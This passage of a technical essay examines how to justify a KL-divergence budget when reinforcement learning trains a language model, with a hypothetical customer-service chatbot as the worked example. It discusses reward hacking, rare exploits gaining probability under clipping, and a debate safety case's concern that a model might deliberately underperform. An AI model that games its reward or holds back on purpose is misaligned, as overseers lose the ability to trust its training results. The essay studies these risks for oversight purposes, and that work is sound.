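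Some logged KLs measure distance from teacher models rather than drift from a starting point. In V4's final stage, DeepSeek trained one model to match more than ten specialist models by minimizing its KL from them. A low KL here means the model has copied its teachers well, including any exploits they learned. A reviewer would need to know how far each teacher had drifted, and how far the final model is from the model before any reinforcement learning.

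### What clipping limits

PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which does not limit total drift. After sampling a batch of responses, the algorithm may update the model several times. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the model produced the batch. Under a typical setting of 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once it has become 1.2 times as likely. Updates driven by other tokens can still raise its probability further, because all tokens share the model's parameters.

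The comparison restarts with each batch, so a token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch can go from one in a million to near certainty in 76 batches. R1-Zero trained on about 650 batches. The limit also applies to each token separately, so it allows a 1,000-token response in which every token becomes 1.2 times as likely, which gives a log ratio of 182 nats. If developers make only one update per batch, the two probabilities are the same and clipping has no effect.

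Several teams have raised the upper limit to encourage exploration. The DAPO team noted that at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% faces no effective limit. They raised the limit to 0.28, Mistral used between 0.26 and 0.28, and NVIDIA used 0.4. At 0.28, the climb from one in a million takes 56 batches, and at 0.4 it takes 42. Mistral wanted rare but useful reasoning steps to be able to gain probability faster, but a higher limit does the same for rare exploits that earn reward.

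In R1's first stage, DeepSeek set the clip ratio to 10, so a token could become 11 times as likely within one batch before clipping took effect. Over six batches at that rate, a token that started out rare enough could become about 1.8 million times as likely. The lower limit, 1 − 10, has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek chose the value for performance and stability, since a lower one can cut off the learning signal from many tokens.

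*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds another short-range check. It ignores a poorly rewarded response if the current model has moved too far from the model that generated it, measured by the average log ratio per token. This protects training from stale data, but the logged ratio could stay near zero for thousands of steps while the model moved steadily away from its starting point.

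## What budget could a validator justify?

Published recipes rarely justify a KL budget, so the following case is hypothetical. All figures about the company, its model and its tests are illustrative.

A software company trains a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The developers start from a model that already follows instructions, train a reward model on 50,000 human comparisons, and run reinforcement learning against its scores. Answers average 500 tokens, and the chatbot can't use tools. The developers say they stop training at 8 nats because the reward model is reliable up to that point.

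### A claim that could fail

"Reliable" is too vague to test, so the validator asks the developers what they expect to observe. They write:

> Training stops when the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over 1,000 held-out prompts, reaches 8 nats per response. People who did not label data for the reward model judge that the answers keep improving up to that point.

This claim rests on four premises.

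| Premise | Test | Evidence that passes | Finding that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model is acceptable | Experts grade 3,000 of its responses, and testers try to provoke a list of serious harms | Experts would deploy it as it is, and nobody finds a listed harm | A listed harm turns up, or the model is too poor to use without further training |
| Reward errors are light-tailed where the trained model goes | At each pilot checkpoint, plot the highest proxy scores and have experts read the 300 top-scoring responses | The plots stay close to a Gaussian, and the top responses are good | The tail gets heavier as KL rises, or one trick recurs among the top responses |
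| The measured curve transfers to this run | Compare the training settings with the pilots', then let a copy of the new run continue to 20 nats and have people rate it | The settings match, and the ratings are within 2.5 points of the pilots' | A setting has changed, or the ratings fall short |
| The KL is correct | Recompute it from both models' weights on fresh responses | The result is within 0.6 nats of the log | The gap is larger, or the log uses different prompts or sampling settings from those in deployment |

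A validator would need to examine the reference model first, because a KL budget ties the trained model to it, including its faults. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, gave unsafe output 15.4% of the time on harmful requests. They then trained it to be safer using GRPO with a KL penalty, but the rate was still 15.3%. Even a very small budget measured from a model like this would not show that the trained model is safe. Latif and colleagues make a similar point about limits on how far a model's weights can move, which restrict improvement as much as deterioration.

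Light tails matter partly because pilot runs can miss a rare exploit. If one training run in five produces an exploit with an enormous score, three pilots will all miss it about half the time. Reading the top-scoring responses helps catch exploits that have already appeared. If 1% of those responses are exploits, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

The evidence on whether curves transfer between model sizes is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for two sizes of policy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KL. Those experiments used a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty, and each setting was run only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.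 But a developer who reuses a budget for a different model size should have to show that it still holds.

An early check of the new run can miss that its true reward peaks sooner than the pilots' did. Suppose it peaks at 6 nats instead of 12, and at the same height. At 2 nats the new run would look better than the pilots because its true reward climbs faster. The decline appears only after the peak, so the test in the table lets a copy of the run continue past the cap.

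Measuring KL correctly requires the right prompts and sampling settings as well as the right formula. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety prompt before every request but tested without it, because users of an open model may not add one. They point out that the small KL values logged with the safety prompt don't limit how much the model's behaviour changes without it.

Their training software sampled at a low temperature and only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability (a setting called top-p), but it computed log-probabilities without applying either setting. This can make the logged KL far too low. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.01%, and training raises it to 4%, with all other probability on one ordinary token. The true KL at that position is 0.20 nats. Top-p sampling at 95% never draws the new token, so the k3 estimate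 would be 0.0008 nats. The gap does no harm if the company deploys the model with the same sampling settings, but a customer who samples from the full distribution would see the new token one time in 25 at that position.

Some developers also clip extreme log ratios to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that clipping introduces an error that more samples can't remove. If the limit is 20 nats, a response with a log ratio of 100 counts as 20, so clipping understates the log ratios of the responses a validator most needs to see.

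### From a curve to a number

To choose the cap, the developers run three pilots that differ only in their random seeds, and train each one well past the expected peak. They save eight checkpoints from each pilot. For every checkpoint, people compare its answers to 1,000 prompts with the reference model's answers. A curve of the form that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning gives these win rates for the middle pilot:

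| KL (nats) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 59.1% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 60.2% |

Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish the checkpoints at 8 and 16 nats by comparing their win rates. Fitting a curve to all eight checkpoints gives a peak at 12 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8.7 to 16.5. Most of that precision comes from the checkpoints past the peak. If the developers had stopped the pilot at 8 nats and fitted only the first four checkpoints, the interval would run from roughly 2 to 70 nats.

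That interval covers only the choice of prompts and raters in one run. Latif and colleagues note that their own intervals likewise leave out differences between training runs and errors by the judge. The validator wants to know where the next run will peak, so the calculation has to include the spread between runs:

1. The three pilots peak at 10, 12 and 15 nats. On a logarithmic scale, their average is 12.2 nats and their standard deviation is a factor of about 1.22.
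2. With only three runs, a new run has a 95% chance of peaking above about 6.1 nats, assuming that peaks vary between runs as a Gaussian does on that scale.
3. The developers check KL every 50 steps. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that reaches its cap near step 1,000 could overshoot by 10% before the next check.
4. Log ratios vary between responses with a standard deviation of 10 nats, so an average over 1,000 responses could be wrong by 0.6 nats.
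5. The largest cap that stays below 6.1 nats after both allowances is (6.1 − 0.6)/1.1, or 5 nats.

The developers' cap of 8 nats therefore fails. Some runs would pass their peak before reaching it, which contradicts the claim that training improves the answers all the way to the cap.

They might reply that this hardly matters, because even if a run peaked at 6 nats, stopping at 8 would lose only about 1% of the gain. They would be right about average quality, and the validator could accept 8 nats for a weaker claim, such as "average quality at the cap is within one point of the best". But in the middle pilot, a cap of 5 nats gives up less than one point of win rate compared with 8, and it leaves less room for rare behaviour that an average doesn't show.

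The raters need to be independent of the reward. Latif and colleagues used the same AI judge to train and evaluate their models, and they list as an open question whether an independent judge would also find gains. A validator would send back a budget based on the training judge's ratings, because that judge's mistakes would raise the reward and rating curves together.

The tests also have to be large enough. Latif and colleagues compared one GRPO checkpoint with its starting model on 200 prompts. With one response per prompt, the trained model was 3.0 points less safe in one test and 5.5 points safer in another. With eight responses per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points. Extra responses reduce sampling noise but not the variation between prompts, so the developers also need many prompts.

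### A second opinion from the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues propose a budget near log(pM), which gives a check that doesn't depend on the pilots. Nobody can measure p, the chance that a response is relevant to a prompt, but the validator can calculate how large it must be to justify a given budget when M is 50,000 comparisons. A budget of 5 nats needs p to be at least 0.3%, while 8 nats needs at least 6%. The lower cap is easier to defend because it holds for smaller values of p, which the developers can only guess.

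The log(pM) rule is a weak check in either direction. The theory gives the minimum KL that could produce a given improvement, and reinforcement learning uses far more. A run can exceed log(pM) because of harmless changes in wording, or overoptimize well below it if the reward model overrates unfamiliar answers. If the rule and the measured curve disagree, the validator should rely on the curve.

### How much the number depends on the assumptions

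A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Lower limit for the next run's peak (nats) | Cap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Accept a 10% risk of passing the peak instead of 5% | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Add a fourth pilot that peaks at 7 nats | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Use expert raters who see every peak 30% earlier | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Fit the best-of-n formula to the same curves | 10.5 | 9.0 |

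The choice of formula alone nearly doubles the cap. The best-of-n formula fits these figures somewhat worse, but no win rate in the middle pilot is more than 1.5 standard errors from its curve. Rafailov and colleagues found that the two formulas fitted their real win rates about equally well, so a developer who wanted a looser cap could choose whichever formula gave one. A validator should require the developers to choose the formula before they see the ratings.

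The caps in the table range from 3.4 to 9 nats, so the right cap is uncertain by a factor of nearly three. Average quality barely depends on the choice, because if the peak is at 12 nats, the lowest cap keeps 87% of the gain and the highest keeps 99%.

A tighter cap is not always the cautious choice, because reinforcement learning is also how developers make models refuse harmful requests. *Safety Instincts* (2025), a study of training models to resist attacks, varied the penalty coefficient:

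| β | Attacks resisted | Effect on general abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Reasoning score down 5.6 points, coding score down 3.7 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best general scores |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | Not given |

The strongest penalty made the model less safe, and the weakest made it less capable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result for safety training that has to survive later fine-tuning. Among runs kept below a KL threshold chosen to preserve helpfulness and variety, those with more KL had higher safety reward after the later fine-tuning. A validator should therefore ask for results at both tighter and looser limits, and ask what the training is for.

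### Choosing a cap for safety

Now suppose the company wants the same cap to prevent a specific harm, such as the chatbot telling a customer to run a command that erases a disk. The reference model does this once in a million responses, and the company will tolerate once in a thousand.

The bound on rare behaviour gives the largest KL that guarantees this:

0.001 × log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats

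Other base rates and tolerances give caps of a similar size:

| Tolerated rate | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0059 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| *Samples without a sighting needed to support the base rate* | *30,000* | *3 million* | *3 billion* |

A cap of 0.006 nats leaves almost no room for training. Picking the better of two candidate answers uses 0.19 nats, so the company could do that on only about one prompt in 33. By the square-root law, average proxy reward could rise by at most 0.11σ. The quality cap of 5 nats is more than 800 times larger, and it would allow a one-in-a-million behaviour to reach 41% of responses. It could guarantee a rate below one in a thousand only if the base rate were about 10⁻²¹⁷⁵ or lower.

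The last row of the table adds a practical obstacle. If the unwanted behavior never appears in N samples, we can conclude only that its base rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean samples from the reference model, that limit is one in a thousand. This equals the tolerated rate, so the safe KL budget is zero. Rare-event estimators would need fewer samples.

Some papers use a simpler formula that ignores the base rate. They apply the limit for scores between 0 and 1, √(K/2), to the change in a behaviour's rate. Latif and colleagues do this for unsafe responses. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a version for harm with √(2K), which is twice as loose. At 5 nats both limits exceed 100%, so they rule nothing out. To guarantee a rise of no more than one in a thousand, the tighter version requires K to be at most 0.000002 nats, a cap about 3,000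 times smaller than the one required when the base rate is taken into account.

When the company can name and recognize a harm, testing the trained model for it is much easier. If testers sample 3,000 of the model's responses and none contains the dangerous command, they can be 95% confident that its rate on those prompts is below one in a thousand. This takes a thousandth of the samples needed to establish the base rate, and it works at any KL. When nobody has named the harm, the developers don't know its base rate, so they can't choose the cap. The KL bound is therefore weakest as a safety argument against harms the company hasn't thought of, which is where the company would most like to use it.

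The validator can approve 5 nats as a limit for quality and still refuse to accept it as the only safety limit. The pilots support the quality limit because average quality depends on what usually happens, which they measure. But a guarantee against rare harm has to cover every policy within the cap, including policies unlike any the pilots tested. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

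The KL measurement still has one use for safety. Anyone with both models can compute a response's log ratio without knowing which harm to look for. If the company logs real conversations and has people read the responses with the highest log ratios, it may find behaviour that no test covered. This review would miss a harmful response with an ordinary log ratio, so it can only supplement the direct tests.

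### Watching the run and reopening the review

Because the cap applies to an average, the validator asks the developers to record the highest KL values and the average for each kind of question, such as questions about deleting data, as well as the overall average KL per response. Training stops when the overall average reaches the cap. If the logged average exceeds the cap by more than the allowance, the developers return to the last checkpoint below the cap and explain what happened.

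Sudden growth in KL warrants a separate alarm. The method in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a trial when the relative increase in KL exceeds a threshold for several steps in a row, to save computing time on unpromising settings. A safety monitor could use a similar rule, but it should compare each step's growth with the pilots' growth at the same stage rather than with a fixed threshold. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, it normally rises by about 20% per step near step 10 and by 0.2% near step 1,000. A fixed threshold loose enough for the start of training, say 25%, would later let KL double in about three steps without an alarm.

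The approval also has limits on use. It covers questions about the company's software, answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the tested sampling settings, and no tools. This follows ordinary practice for banks' models, where the Federal Reserve's guidance calls for further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. Certain changes reopen the review even if the chatbot's job stays the same:

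| Change | Why the old evidence lapses | What the developers redo |
|---|---|---|
| New reward model, or new data in the old one | The curve reflects the old model's errors | Pilots, ratings and tail checks |
| New optimizer | Different methods use different amounts of KL for the same gain or damage | Pilots and ratings |
| New or reset reference model | KL starts again from zero and the base rates change | KL from the original model, and tests of the new reference |
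| Longer answers, or tools | At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer uses 5 nats and a 2,000-token answer uses 20 | The curve for long episodes, and the cap per episode |
| New system prompt or sampling settings | The measured KL no longer describes what users receive | The KL measurement and the direct tests for harm |

Developers can have good reasons for some of these changes. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resetting the reference helps because the penalty then holds the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well. A reset is still a reason for review, even if it improves the model, because it changes what the KL value means.

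OpenAI has published its own triggers, though for a different kind of document. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A trigger tied to the reward would act earlier, before anyone can measure a change in capability.

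### What safety cases ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A KL budget would fit naturally in one, but the closest published examples approach optimization differently.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an established assurance method for machine learning to reinforcement learning. Developers have to record the reward function in a log, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see while they build the system. The method includes tests for reward hacking but doesn't require a limit on how hard training may optimize the reward.

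In the worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal at least 60% of the time and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers draw on experience to plan an initial 500 training episodes. The vehicle passes their tests with a success rate of 60.2% and an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The independent team, whose test plan is hidden from the developers, then starts the vehicle close to an obstacle. It fails both requirements, succeeding 57.6% of the time and spending 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. A validator of a KL budget could likewise choose some of the rating prompts in secret.

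*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case that requires more optimization. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The safety argument requires training to continue until neither copy can do much better, because a model that falls short of the best strategy might be holding back on purpose, and stopping early would remove the evidence that it isn't.

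A developer can't rely on both the argument for a KL cap and the debate argument for the same reward. The first assumes that the reward becomes untrustworthy if training optimizes it too far, while the second assumes that it stays trustworthy when training optimizes it nearly as far as possible. Buhl and colleagues recognize that the debate argument depends on the quality of the reward, and write that with a bad reward function, more exploration won't necessarily lead to better outcomes.

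Their sketch does include a number that a validator could examine. The developers state an error rate and then argue that the deployment can tolerate it, conservatively treating every error as the worst one possible. Like the calculation that gave 0.006 nats, this starts from what the deployment can tolerate and works back to what training must achieve. A similar figure is also missing, because Buhl and colleagues don't know what level of systematic error by the human judges would be "low enough".

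On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organizes safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. A stated KL budget would fit among the technical safeguards, but neither document has a heading for it.

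### Discipline or false precision?

Aouad and colleagues describe fixing a divergence budget in advance as the consensus recipe for preventing overoptimization. In the hypothetical case, the company benefited from writing down a budget instead of reporting only a coefficient. As a result, it had to run pilots past the peak, find independent raters and say which changes would void its evidence, and it learned that its original number didn't support its original claim.

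Critics also have reason to object to the cap of 5 nats, which comes from three pilots, a formula without a theory behind it, and raters whose judgment is another proxy. If customers like confident answers and can't check them, their ratings may keep rising while the answers get less accurate. The company would then have found the budget that maximizes ratings rather than accuracy. A number with a confidence interval can also look more trustworthy than an admission of ignorance, and managers may treat a run at 4.9 nats as safe and one at 5.1 as dangerous when there is no real difference between them.

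The company could measure some of this imprecision by having two groups rate the same checkpoints, for example customers and support engineers, with the engineers trying out each answer. If the engineers' ratings peak at 8 nats and the customers' at 12, the gap estimates how much the choice of judge matters, and the engineers' curve should set the cap. If the engineers' ratings never rise, the problem is the reward model, and changing the KL budget won't fix it.
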